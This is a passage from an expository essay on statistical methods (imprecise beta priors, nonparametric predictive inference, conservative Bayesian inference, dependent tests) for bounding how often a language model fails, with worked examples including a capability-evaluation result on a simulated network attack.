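The prior can still matter after a large test, as the row for q below 0.001 shows. Bernard calls the common belief to the contrary false and gives the example of 100 observations in which an event never occurs. With s = 1, the probability that the event's rate exceeds 0.001 can be anything from 0 to 0.905. (His slide gives these figures for the probability that the rate is below 0.001, but his formula gives 0.095 to 1 for that.) A clean test of 100 is likely whether the rate is just above or just below 0.001, so it hardly helps to distinguish the two. After 300 clean tasks, the probability that q is below 0.001 is 0.26 under the uniform prior and 0.56 under Jeffreys' prior, so either number reported alone mostly reflects the prior.

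### Failure-free runs

The lower probability of a failure-free run has a particularly simple form when s = 1. At the cautious end of the set, the probability that the next task succeeds after n successes is n / (n + 1). If it does succeed, there have been n + 1 successes, and the probability for the following task is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Multiplying these for m tasks gives

n/(n + 1) × (n + 1)/(n + 2) × … × (n + m − 1)/(n + m) = n / (n + m)

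because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. With n = 300 and m = 100, this is 300/400, or 0.75. The upper probability is 1, since nothing in the test shows that the model can fail at all. With s = 2, the lower probability falls to n(n + 1) / ((n + m)(n + m + 1)), or 0.56.

By the same formula, the number of clean tests n must be at least mp / (1 − p) to give a lower probability p of completing m tasks without a failure. A firm that wants a lower probability of 0.95 for the next 100 tasks needs 1,900 clean tests, and for 0.99 it needs 9,900.

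Far fewer tests are needed if a few failures can be tolerated. Coolen and Coolen-Schrijner, in *Nonparametric predictive inference for voting systems*, calculate how many components an engineer must test, with no failures, before trusting a system that needs eight working ones. If the system has exactly eight components, a lower probability of working of 0.99 requires 792 tests without a failure. If it has twelve and needs any eight to work, 15 such tests are enough. The same arithmetic applies to a user who needs eight good answers from a language model and can recognise and discard up to four bad ones.

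### Prediction without a prior

Coolen and Coolen-Schrijner's method, nonparametric predictive inference, predicts future results directly from past ones, without starting from a set of priors. Coolen introduced it for success-or-failure data in *Low structure imprecise predictive inference for Bayes' problem* (1998). This version relies on Bruce Hill's assumption that after n observations on a line, the next is equally likely to fall into any of the n + 1 gaps between and around them.

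To apply this to successes and failures, we can assume that tasks lie on a line in order of difficulty and that the model succeeds on every task below some unknown level. If it succeeded on all n tested tasks, that level is above the hardest of them. The hardest of all n + m tested and future tasks is equally likely to be any one of them, so it is among the tested tasks with probability n / (n + m). In that case, every future task is easier than one the model has already completed, so the model will succeed on all of them. If the hardest task is a future one, the model may or may not succeed on it. The lower probability that the model succeeds on all m future tasks is therefore n / (n + m) and the upper probability is 1, as in the imprecise beta model with s = 1.

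Coolen's method needs fewer assumptions than the beta model. The beta model assumes a fixed failure rate q, which makes sense only for an unlimited supply of similar tasks. Coolen's method assumes that the n + m actual tasks are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It uses no prior and doesn't require choosing s.

The two methods agree on events such as "at least eight of the next ten tasks succeed", but they can differ on exact counts. Coolen and Utkin give the example of 400 pumps in American nuclear plants, six of which failed to run normally throughout 1972. For the event that none of 400 similar pumps fails in the following year, nonparametric predictive inference and the imprecise beta model with s = 1 both give bounds of 0.0076 and 0.0153. For exactly six failures, nonparametric predictive inference gives 0.057 to 0.227, while the beta model gives only about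 0.114 to 0.115. On the line of difficulty, some future cases may fall into the same gap as the unknown level, and these could succeed or fail. Coolen's bounds allow for every possible combination of these outcomes, whereas each beta prior puts a definite distribution on where the level lies, and the shape of these priors largely explains the beta model's narrow range for an exact count.

### Ten attempts at a simulated attack

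In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. In May, AISI reported 6 completions in 10 attempts by a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the model), as Shah (2026) noted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The counted event here is a completed attack, so k is the number of completions and the formulas give bounds on the completion rate. Because all the attempts were on one simulated network, the bounds leave out how the rate might differ on other networks.

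| | Earlier checkpoint (3 in 10) | Newer checkpoint (6 in 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Range of means, s = 1 | 0.27 to 0.36 | 0.55 to 0.64 |
| Range of means, s = 2 | 0.25 to 0.42 | 0.50 to 0.67 |
| 95% Clopper–Pearson interval | 0.07 to 0.65 | 0.26 to 0.88 |
| 95% posterior envelope, s = 2 | 0.06 to 0.69 | 0.23 to 0.89 |

Even with s = 2, the ranges of means do not overlap, but the Clopper–Pearson intervals overlap from 0.26 to 0.65. As with the ten coin tosses, the range of means covers only the uncertainty from the choice of prior. It leaves out the sampling uncertainty in each posterior, whose standard deviation here is 0.12 to 0.14, so the gap between the ranges does not establish that the newer checkpoint is clearly better.

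Hutter (2009), in *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, calls the range across priors a robust interval and the spread of one posterior a credible interval. An assessor who wants to report both kinds of uncertainty together can use the posterior envelope, which spans the credible intervals of all the posteriors in the set. In the table, it runs from the lowest 2.5th percentile to the highest 97.5th percentile. With s = 1, the envelope is the Clopper–Pearson interval.

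Treating the range of means as the whole uncertainty understates it more severely as tests get larger, because the range narrows in proportion to 1/n, while the standard deviation of each posterior shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. With 300 completions in 1,000 attempts and s = 2, the range would be 0.002 wide, but each posterior would have a standard deviation of about 0.014.

Overlapping intervals do not show which checkpoint is better, either. A more informative measure is the probability that the newer checkpoint has the higher completion rate, calculated using a separate imprecise beta model for each. With s = 1, this probability lies between 0.82 and 0.97. One minus the lower bound is 0.185, which is also the one-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test, a standard frequentist comparison of two proportions. With s = 2, the bounds are 0.67 and 0.99. The newer checkpoint is probably better,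 but ten attempts each are too few to be sure.

If a decision requires 95% probability, some priors in the set may reach that threshold while others do not. Benavoli, Mangili and colleagues (2014), in *Imprecise Dirichlet process with application to the hypothesis test on the probability that X ≤ Y*, recommend reporting the result as undecided in that case. They compared this approach, using a related set of priors, with a standard test of whether one group tends to score higher than another. In samples of 20, up to almost a fifth of the comparisons were undecided, and the standard test did no better than guessing on those.

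### The choice of s

Nobody has derived the right value of s, so a critic can fairly object that Walley replaced one arbitrary choice, the prior, with another. According to Coolen and Utkin, Walley recommended 1 or 2 because the results then agree with frequentist methods. Coolen and Utkin describe the imprecise Dirichlet model as popular but "not undisputed".

The choice of s makes little difference when there are many failures. For 60 failures in 300 tasks, the means range from 0.199 to 0.203 with s = 1 and from 0.199 to 0.205 with s = 2. After a test with no failures, the upper mean is s / (n + s), so doubling s nearly doubles it. An estimate from a single beta prior is just as sensitive to the choice of prior.

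The arguments for s = 1 are fairly strong for success-or-failure data. It is the smallest value for which the set's bounds include the Clopper–Pearson limits. Jeffreys' prior is in the set, at t = ½. After a failure-free run, the bounds also include the answers from the uniform prior, which is outside the set. Coolen's method gives the same bounds for such a run without any constant. The case for s = 2 comes mostly from data with many categories, where Bernard found that the set with s = 2 covered all the priors he thought reasonable. He also wrote in 2006 that the question was not settled and that nobody had found a principle that sets an upper limit on s.

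An assessor can interpret s by how many successful tasks it takes to halve the upper probability that the next one fails, from 1 to ½. It takes one success with s = 1 and ten with s = 10. The intervals are also nested, so a larger s gives a range that contains the range from a smaller s. If a report gives results for both s = 1 and s = 2, readers can see how much they depend on the choice of s.

### Learning too fast from zero counts

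*A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models* (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013) describes a case in which s = 2 was far too small. The systems studied had four redundant components, and the danger was that several would fail together. The analyst expected 95% of failure events to involve one component, 3% two, 1.5% three and 0.5% all four. Of 36 recorded events, 35 involved one component and one involved two.

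With s = 2 and these expectations as prior means, the estimated share of three-component failures drops from 0.015 to 0.03/38, or about 0.0008. The estimate falls by a factor of nineteen because none of the 36 events was a three-component failure, even though the analyst expected only about one in 67. Troffaes and colleagues concluded that the model "learns too fast from the data in case of zero counts".

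The problem with this result comes from combining an informative range for t with a small s. The analyst claims to know that three-component failures are rare, but gives that knowledge the weight of only two observations. The result does not count directly against the near-ignorance set, which has an upper prior mean of 1. After 36 events without a three-component failure, that set's upper bound is 2/38, or 0.053, which is not overconfident.

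Someone assessing a language model could easily make the same mistake. Suppose earlier versions of the model suggest that it makes a serious error on no more than 1% of tasks, so t lies between 0 and 0.01. With s = 2, a test of 300 tasks without a serious error reduces the upper mean to 0.02/302, or about 0.00007. But a model with q = 0.001, fifteen times that figure, would pass the same test 74% of the time, so the test cannot justify such a low upper mean.

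Troffaes and colleagues choose s by asking how much evidence would change the analyst's mind. The upper value of s is the number of one-component failures in a row that would persuade the analyst to halve the upper probability of a multiple failure. The lower value is the number of multiple failures in a row that would persuade the analyst to halve the lower probability of a one-component failure. They suggest 10 and 1 for their example, which gives a range of 0.0004 to 0.0033 for three-component failures. For the language model, an assessor might want 200 clean tasks before halving her upper expectation of 0.01. With s = 200, that expectation falls to 2/500, or 0.004, after 300 clean tasks.

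### Conflict between prior and data

Allowing s to vary also helps when test results contradict the assessor's expectations. If s is fixed and the prior mean lies between t₁ and t₂, the range of posterior means has the width

s(t₂ − t₁) / (n + s)

The width of the range does not depend on k, so the range is as narrow after a result the assessor thought almost impossible as after one she had predicted. Troffaes and colleagues follow a suggestion of Walley's and also let s vary from s₁ to s₂. The lower mean is then the smaller of (k + s₁t₁)/(n + s₁) and (k + s₂t₁)/(n + s₂), and the upper mean is the larger of these expressions with t₂ in place of t₁.

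Suppose an assessor expects a failure rate between 0.01 and 0.05 and runs 100 tasks. The table compares a fixed s of 50 with an s that can be anywhere from 10 to 50.

| Test result | s = 50 | s from 10 to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 failures in 100 | 0.023 to 0.037 | 0.023 to 0.037 |
| 30 failures in 100 | 0.203 to 0.217 | 0.203 to 0.277 |

Three failures are in line with the prior, and the two methods give identical ranges. With thirty failures, which conflict with the prior, the range with a varying s is more than five times as wide as the range with a fixed s. The extra width comes from the different weights the prior could still have despite this conflict. It gives the assessor a reason to investigate why the results conflict with the prior. The new model may be worse than earlier versions, or the tasks may differ from the ones she had in mind.

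The near-ignorance set cannot give this warning, because its prior means cover the whole range from 0 to 1 and no observed failure rate can fall outside it. The warning is possible only when the assessor chooses a narrower range of prior means.

An unexpectedly good result also counts as a conflict. If the same assessor sees no failures in 300 tasks, a fixed s of 50 gives a range of 0.0014 to 0.0071. Letting s vary from 10 to 50 reduces the lower end to 0.0003 but leaves the upper end at 0.0071. The model may be much better than she expected, but the upper end, which is the cautious estimate, falls no faster than with s fixed at 50.

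## Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference starts from a few statements that an assessor may be able to defend, such as that there is a 90% probability that the language model fails on at most one task in a thousand, and assumes nothing else about the prior. By contrast, every prior in the imprecise beta model is a beta distribution, and few assessors could explain why their opinion of a language model should have that shape.

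The assessor states her beliefs as probabilities that q lies in certain ranges. She considers every prior consistent with these beliefs and reports only the lower probability of the claim she hopes to make, which is the lowest probability that any of these priors gives it after updating. Because she cannot update infinitely many priors one by one, the mathematical task is to prove which prior gives the lowest probability.

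### A shortcut in reactor licensing

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced the method to examine an argument from the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The software in the reactor's main protection system was originally required to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure, and the regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000. At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that anyone reasonably confident of one in 10,000 could safely treat one in 1,000 as the true rate in calculations for the whole plant.

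Bishop and colleagues asked whether this step is ever valid. Suppose an expert believes only that q is at most y, with probability 1 − x. Her probability of failure on the next demand is the mean of q. The worst prior puts probability 1 − x on q = y and x on q = 1, so the mean can be as high as

x + y − xy

The doubt x adds directly to the result. To treat 0.001 as a safe figure because she believes q is at most 0.0001, an expert must be 99.91% sure of that belief, which is far more than "reasonably confident".

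Tests without failures quickly lower the worst-case mean. A single success rules out q = 1, so the worst prior has to place the expert's doubt at a lower failure rate. For an expert who is 99% sure that q is at most 0.0005, the worst-case mean is 0.0105 before testing and 0.00057 after 50 tests without a failure. The mean can never drop below 0.0005, because the worst prior puts no probability on lower rates.

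### Why the worst prior sits on a few points

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, applied the method to failure-free runs. Their assessor gives some probability to the software having no faults (q = 0), but doesn't specify how often it fails if it has faults. They asked which values of q for the remaining probability would make the forecast after a clean test most pessimistic. Values near q = 1 have little effect because such software would almost certainly have failed the test, and values near q = 0 have little effect because such software would rarely fail later. The worst case is a failure rate in between, low enough for the software to have passed the test by luck and high enough for it to fail later.

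They also proved that the worst prior can put all the probability of each range in the assessor's beliefs on a single point. Suppose a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 0.002 or 0.01. It then completes 300 tasks without a failure with probability 0.299, and 400 with probability 0.233. A model with a single rate of 0.00402 has the same 0.299 probability of completing 300 tasks, but only a 0.200 probability of completing 400. The first model is more likely to complete 400 because, if it has completed 300 without a failure, its rate is probably the lower of the two. Replacing the two rates with one therefore fits the test results equally well but gives a more pessimistic forecast. The same replacement works for any distribution within a range.

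### The result for a clean test

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, found the worst prior for any number of ranges. Suppose the assessor gives probability p_i to range i, and the model completes n tasks without a failure. If the prior puts p_i at the point x_i, the probability that the model also completes the next m tasks is

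L = Σ p_i (1 − x_i)^(n + m) / Σ p_i (1 − x_i)^n

The x_i that make L as small as possible depend on one particular failure rate, z, which satisfies

L = (1 − z)^m · (n + m) / n

Within each range, the worst prior puts the probability at the point nearest to z, which is z itself in the range that contains it and an endpoint in every other range. Salako and Muhammad therefore describe z as an attractor.

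L depends on z and z depends on L, so the solution is a fixed point: the one pair of values that satisfies both equations. At this point, moving the probability at z to a slightly lower or higher rate would improve the forecast. The formula for z comes from asking how much each rate q pulls the forecast down, which is proportional to

(1 − q)^n · (L − (1 − q)^m)

The first factor is the probability that a model with failure rate q passes the test. The second is the overall forecast minus that model's chance of a clean run. As q rises, the first factor shrinks and the second grows, and their product is largest at q = z.

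### A worked example with 300 clean tests

An assessor is 90% sure that q is at most 0.001 and wants to know the probability that the model will complete 100 tasks without a failure. Before testing, the worst prior puts 0.9 at q = 0.001 and 0.1 at q = 1. A model with q = 0.001 completes all 100 tasks with probability 0.905, so the lower probability is 0.9 × 0.905, or about 0.81.

After 300 clean tests, she can solve the two equations by repeated substitution. Putting L = 0.81 into the second equation gives z = 0.0050. She then puts 0.9 of the probability at 0.001 and 0.1 at 0.0050 in the first equation, which gives L = 0.8951. Another round gives z = 0.0040 and L = 0.8947, and further rounds change almost nothing. The tests have raised the lower probability from about 0.81 to about 0.895. The worst prior puts 0.9 of the probability at 0.001 and 0.1 near 0.004.

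A model with q = 0.004 passes 300 tests about 30% of the time and then completes the next 100 tasks about 67% of the time. The product above, which measures how strongly a rate affects the forecast, is 0.068 for this rate, compared with 0.042 for a rate of 0.002 and 0.026 for a rate of 0.01. The tests reduce the probability of the 0.004 rate from 0.1 to 0.043. More clean tests would reduce it further, but the lower probability of completing the next 100 tasks could never exceed 0.905, the value for a model with a failure rate of 0.001.

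For comparison, the imprecise beta model with s = 1 gave a lower probability of 0.75 from the same 300 tests. The figure here is higher because of the assessor's initial belief, so how far it can be trusted depends on how well she can defend that belief. For a run of 1,000 tasks, the lower probability is only 0.35, and no number of tests without failures could raise it above 0.37.

### Claims about the failure rate

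Other claims have other worst priors. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, review the version for a claim that q is at most some bound b. The assessor has an initial probability θ that q is at most ε, where ε is smaller than b. They call ε an engineering goal, since it is the stricter target that developers aim for. To make the claim look as weak as possible, the worst prior puts θ at ε, the rate in the favourable range that is least likely to pass the test. It puts the other 1 − θ just above b, where the claim is false but a clean test is still as likely as possible. After n clean tests, the lowest posterior probability of the claim is

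θ(1 − ε)^n / ( θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n )

For the claim that q is at most 0.01, with θ = 0.9, ε = 0.001 and n = 300, this is 0.6666 / (0.6666 + 0.0049), or about 0.993. A run of 300 tests without a failure is about fifteen times as likely at a failure rate of 0.001 as at 0.01, so it distinguishes well between the two rates.

For her original claim, that q is at most 0.001, b equals ε, so the two powers in the formula cancel and the answer is θ. Her worst-case confidence therefore stays at 0.9 after any number of clean tests. The worst prior puts 0.9 at exactly 0.001 and 0.1 just above it. Any test result is practically as likely under one rate as under the other, so no test can change the odds between them. Higher confidence may well be justified, since most priors in the set would give more than 0.9, but nothing she has said rules out the worst one.

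She can overcome this by adding beliefs about low failure rates. Suppose she also gives a 70% probability to q being at most 0.0005. The worst prior must then put a probability of 0.7 at 0.0005, and a model with that failure rate passes tests more often than one with a rate just above 0.001. Her confidence that q is at most 0.001 rises to 0.91 after 300 clean tests and 0.97 after 3,000. But, as Bishop and colleagues admit, experts are very poor at judging the extreme ends of a distribution, where these additional beliefs lie.

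The table shows how the worst-case results after 300 clean tests depend on her initial probability that q is at most 0.001.

| Worst-case result | Initial belief 50% | Initial belief 90% | Initial belief 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run of 100 tasks, before testing | 0.452 | 0.814 | 0.896 |
| Clean run of 100 tasks, after testing | 0.835 | 0.895 | 0.904 |
| q at most 0.01, after testing | 0.938 | 0.993 | 0.999 |
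| q at most 0.001, after testing | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 95% upper bound on q, after testing | 0.0108 | 0.0035 | 0.0010 |

The tests remove most of the disagreement about the next 100 tasks but none of the disagreement about the original claim. The bound of 0.0108 is slightly higher than the Clopper–Pearson bound of 0.0099, even though the assessor gives a probability of one half to q being at most 0.001. This is because the set includes priors that put the other half of the probability just above 0.0108, which no beta distribution in the near-ignorance set with s = 1 can do.

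### A prior can be the worst for one question and the best for another

The worst prior for the 100-task run assigns no probability to values of q above 0.004. An assessor who reused it to judge whether q is at most 0.01 would get a probability of 1, the most optimistic answer possible, when the correct lower probability is 0.993. Salako and Muhammad conclude that a prior is conservative only relative to the claim, the statistical model, the beliefs and the observations. An assessor therefore has to find a separate worst prior for each claim.

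Priors that look pessimistic can be especially misleading. Strigini and Povyakalo consider an assessor who thinks the software is equally likely to have faults or have none, and who uses a uniform distribution for q if it has faults. Faulty software would then fail half the time on average. After 300 clean tests, this prior gives a probability of 0.998 that the next 300 tasks will also be clean, because it puts so little probability on nonzero failure rates low enough for faulty software to pass the tests. The lowest probability consistent with the same 50% belief that the software has no faults is about 0.83.

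Because the worst case depends on the question, the answer to one question can't safely be reused to calculate another. Bishop and colleagues warn against putting the worst-case mean of q into (1 − q)^m. In the worked example that mean is 0.00113, which would give 0.893 for the run of 100 tasks and 0.32 for 1,000 tasks. The correct lower probabilities are 0.895 and 0.35, so both errors are on the cautious side.

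### Conservatism and robustness

Walley's sets and conservative Bayesian inference use much of the same mathematics for different purposes. Salako and Muhammad describe robust Bayesian analysis as a way to find out how sensitive an answer is to the prior. The analyst computes lower and upper bounds on the answer, and if the gap between them is small, her ignorance about the prior does not matter much. A conservative assessor looks only at the unfavourable bound and asks whether it is good enough for the decision.

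In the worked example, the upper probability of a clean run of 100 tasks is 1, because the set includes a prior with 0.9 of its probability at q = 0 and 0.1 at q = 1, and the tests rule out q = 1. The range is therefore 0.895 to 1. A robust analyst might call this too wide, since the chance of at least one failure could be anything from zero to more than one in ten. The conservative assessor uses only the lower end of the range, so she can accept the model if the firm needs a probability of at least 0.85, but rejects it if the firm needs 0.95, even though the model may never fail.

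Her rejection means only that the evidence does not yet justify deployment. An unfavourable bound can result from a poor model or from a good one about which the assessor has stated too little, and the upper bound helps a reader see which is possible.

### Does anyone believe a two-point prior?

Nobody believes that a language model's failure rate must be either exactly 0.001 or about 0.004, and a Bayesian might object that nobody need accept an inference from a prior that nobody holds. Salako and Muhammad reply that the assessor's opinion consists of the probabilities she has stated, and that the worst prior only shows how bad the answer could be while remaining consistent with them.

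The reply answers the complaint about point masses well. A prior that spreads probability 0.9 evenly between 0.0009 and 0.001, and 0.1 evenly between 0.003 and 0.005, gives 0.899 for the 100-task run, which is lower than most priors would give. Narrower spreads can bring the figure arbitrarily close to 0.895, so banning point masses would not change the bound.

But the smoother prior is still odd, because it puts almost all the favourable probability near the upper limit of its range. Most assessors who are 90% sure that q is at most 0.001 would think it might well be much smaller. A Beta(1, 2301) prior also gives a 90% probability to q being at most 0.001. After 300 clean tests, it gives a 0.963 probability of completing 100 tasks without a failure. The remaining 0.037 chance of a failure is about a third of the worst-case 0.105. Bishop and colleagues concede that their own earliest version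 was "too conservative" to represent what an expert believes about low failure rates.

An assessor who finds the worst prior absurd should be able to say which feature she rejects, and can then add a belief that excludes it. Adding the belief that q is at most 0.0005 with probability 0.7 raises the lower probability for the 100-task run from 0.895 to 0.931. Salako and Muhammad show that if she keeps dividing the ranges more finely and takes each range's probability from a single beta prior, the worst-case answer converges to the answer from that prior. The method therefore works with anything from one stated belief to a complete distribution, and the assessor can stop adding beliefs when she can't justify any more.

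Their comparison with the uniform prior shows how much a prior's exact shape can matter. When they kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of q and discarded its shape within each range, the number of failure-free tests needed for a 99% probability of succeeding on the next 46 tasks rose about tenfold.

### One failure in 300

The method is very sensitive to failures. If the model fails one of the 300 tasks, the assessor with a single belief gets a lower probability of zero for the 100-task run and zero confidence that q is at most 0.01. This happens because the worst prior now puts the favourable 0.9 at q = 0, where a failure is impossible, so the observed failure eliminates it and leaves all the remaining probability on unfavourable rates.

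Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage. When a product thought to be free of design faults fails, engineers usually take it out of service and look for the cause, because the argument for trusting it no longer holds. This defence is reasonable for simple protection software, but one failure in 300 tasks is ordinary for a language model, and few people would have argued that the model could never fail. Salako and Zhao make the same point about self-driving cars, whose software relies on machine learning and so cannot be expected to be free of faults.

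The assessor can build this into her beliefs by setting a minimum failure rate. If she is certain that q is at least 0.0001, the worst-case confidence that q is at most 0.01, after one failure in 300 tasks, is 0.64 instead of zero. Oddly, ruling out a nearly perfect model raises her confidence, because every favourable failure rate that remains could have produced the failure she saw. The result depends heavily on the minimum. If she lowers it to 0.00001, the confidence falls to 0.15. The uniform prior gives 0.80 from the same results and doesn't require her to choose a minimum.

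### Where the initial 90% could come from

The initial belief has to rest on evidence other than the 300 tests, or the assessor would count the same results twice. For conventional software, Salako and Muhammad list as evidence successful operation elsewhere, detailed analysis of parts of the code and the quality of the development process. An engineer can sometimes prove that a short program meets its specification, but can't do this for a language model because it has no specification.

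Expert judgement alone is a weak substitute. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters do. A software expert sees few products and seldom learns their true failure rates. An expert who says she is 90% sure about a new language model may have no record of past predictions against which to check whether such statements are right nine times in ten.

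A track record of similar products gives the number a clearer meaning. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner types have an accident on at most one flight in ten million, while the other 10% have one on every hundredth flight. A passenger who knows only this faces a risk of about one in a thousand when flying on a new type, and almost all of that risk comes from the bad 10%. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini use the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant to show that assessments made before operation can occasionally be badly wrong, and argue that risk estimates should include this possibility explicitly.

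The developer of a language model could construct a similar record. Suppose it has released ten versions for the same job, and long use has shown that nine of them failed on at most one task in a thousand. The imprecise beta model with s = 1 gives a probability between 0.82 and 0.91 that the next version will also stay within that limit, so even this favourable record does not support a lower probability of 90%. The calculation also assumes that the versions are comparable, that users reported their failures, and that each version completed enough tasks to establish such a low rate. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed testing experimentally whether compliance with software standards justifies the confidence people derive from it. Developers of language models would need an equivalent test of their own release process.

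### Evidence from an earlier version

A firm that replaces one version of a model with another may have thousands of scored tasks from the old one. Discarding them wastes evidence, but counting them all as tests of the new version assumes that nothing relevant has changed. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to use the old results without that assumption. An assessor states a probability that the new system is no worse than the old one, and the method finds the worst-case joint prior for the two failure rates that is consistent with this probability and the assessor's other beliefs.

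Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, give a numerical example for a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions. The assessor is 80% sure, for each season, that the car fails in at most one driving scenario in 10,000. She is also 90% sure that its summer failure rate is no higher than its winter rate. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the worst-case confidence that the summer rate is at most 0.001 is 0.844 with no winter evidence and 0.899 with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. They estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

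These confidence figures appear to be too high for the stated beliefs. With no winter evidence, the formula for a single failure rate gives 0.827. With 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure, a prior that meets all three beliefs gives 0.847. That prior assigns probability 0.7 to a failure rate of 0.0001 in both seasons, 0.1 to a rate just above 0.001 in both, 0.1 to a car that never fails in winter but has a rate just above 0.001 in summer, and 0.1 to a car that always fails in winter but has a rate of 0.0001 in summer. The winter scenarios are then worth about 160 summer ones, so the estimated exchange rate is still of the right order of magnitude.

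More seriously, under the same prior, confidence after 10,000 winter scenarios without a failure is only 0.755, lower than before any driving. Such a long record makes it more probable that the car never fails in winter, and under this prior such a car does badly in summer. An assessor might find that combination far-fetched, but she could not rely on a long record until she added a belief that excludes it.

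Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the car's software fixed and leave changes to the system for later work. Switching to a new language model changes the system, and a firm may change the instructions and connected tools at the same time. The new version could be better on average but worse at the firm's tasks, so a higher benchmark score is weak grounds for 90% confidence that it is no worse at them. Running both versions on the same sample of the firm's tasks would give more direct evidence, but the assessor could not then count the new version's results again as new tests.

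The firm can also gather evidence during use. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose releasing a system on a limited scale and extending its use as safe operation builds confidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes each stage as depending on a conservative bound for a limited period ahead, to contain the risk while there is still little evidence.

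How far such a release can expand depends on the firm's initial beliefs. Suppose the firm requires a lower probability of 0.95 that each batch of tasks will be free of failures. If its only initial belief is that q is at most 0.001 with probability 0.9, it cannot release the model before testing. After 300 clean tests it can allow a batch of 45 tasks, but no later batch can exceed 51, however well the model performs. If the firm could instead justify a 90% probability that q is practically zero, the formula from Strigini and Povyakalo would give a lower probability of about 0.97 that any clean period is followed by another of the same length, and the firm could double its total use at every stage. Hardly anyone could defend that belief for a language model's ordinary errors, but it is more plausible for one narrowly defined catastrophic failure, particularly if separate software blocks the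 action that would cause it.

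## Dependent tests, scoring errors and uncertain use

Every bound so far assumes that the tests are independent, that the scoring is correct and that the test tasks come from the operational profile. Using a set of priors does not protect against a false assumption, because the assessor updates every prior with the same binomial formula, and an error in that formula distorts both the lower and upper answers. The assessor can instead assume a limit on the size of each kind of error and calculate how far it moves the bound on q.

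### Tests that succeed or fail together

Suppose the 300 clean tests consist of 30 groups of ten, each built from one template, and the model always gets all ten tasks in a group right or all ten wrong. The assessor then has only 30 independent results, and the 95% Clopper–Pearson bound on q rises from about 1% (1 − 0.05^(1/300)) to 9.5% (1 − 0.05^(1/30)).

A wider set of priors does not correct for this dependence. In the imprecise beta model, raising s from 1 to 10 gives an upper mean of 10/310, which happens to equal 1/31, the upper mean for 30 independent results with s = 1. But the highest 95% bound on q is only 0.050, about half of what it should be, because the posterior at that end of the set, Beta(10, 300), is still as narrow as 300 independent results would make it.

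Complete agreement within groups is an extreme case. Let c be the probability that all ten tasks in a group share one outcome, and suppose that otherwise the ten are independent. The probability that a group has no failures is

c(1 − q) + (1 − c)(1 − q)^10

and the 95% bound is the value of q at which the 30th power of this expression falls to 0.05.

| Probability c that a group shares one outcome | 95% upper bound on q |
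|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.019 |
| 0.9 | 0.057 |
| 1 | 0.095 |

The bound rises with c, so an assessor who will assert only that c is at most 0.5 can use 0.019 as the bound. Even a moderate limit on c lowers the bound considerably, because most of the increase occurs when c is close to 1.

The clean test cannot supply that limit, because every group contains ten successes whether or not its tasks depend on one another. Miller's clustered standard error is also zero, because no score differs from the average. The assessor has to rely on what she knows about how the test was built, or use the same templates for a harder test that produces enough failures to show whether they cluster.

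Dependence between tests lowers a forecast less if the tasks in use are linked in the same way. With s = 1, the lower probability of completing 100 tasks without a failure was 300/400, or 0.75. If both the tests and the next 100 tasks come in linked groups of ten, the lower probability is 30/40, which is also 0.75. If only the tests are grouped, it drops to 30/130, or 0.23.

Running each test in a fresh session removes the most obvious source of dependence, but Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues warn that the way testers design, order or batch tasks can still introduce some. One agent's result may also depend on another's if supposedly isolated agents, tested side by side, can exchange messages or files.

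### Doubt about independence

An assessor may think the tests are independent without being sure. Salako and Zhao let her state a probability that the tests are dependent, and find the least favourable prior consistent with everything she has stated. They use a model that Klotz published in 1973, in which each result can depend on the one before it. Its two unknowns are the overall failure rate q and the probability λ that a test fails if the previous one failed. If λ equals q, the tests are independent. If λ is larger, failures come in bursts, and if it is smaller, failures and successes tend to alternate.

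The probability of n clean tests in this model is

(1 − q) · (1 − (1 − λ)q / (1 − q))^(n − 1)

For a language model with q = 0.01, the probability of 300 tests without a failure is 5% under independence. It rises to 22% if λ is 0.5, 73% if λ is 0.9 and 99% if λ is 1. In the last case the first result determines all the others, so 300 successes are no better evidence than one.

Salako and Zhao bound the posterior probability that q is at most some limit b. The assessor states an initial probability θ that q is at most a stricter target ε, as in the earlier version with independent tests, and also a probability φ that the tests are positively dependent. If she rules out negative dependence, and φ is no larger than 1 − θ, the lowest posterior probability after n clean tests is

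θ(1 − ε)^n / ( θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − b)^n + φ(1 − b) )

The last term, which corresponds to a model with a failure rate just above b and λ = 1, doesn't shrink as n grows.

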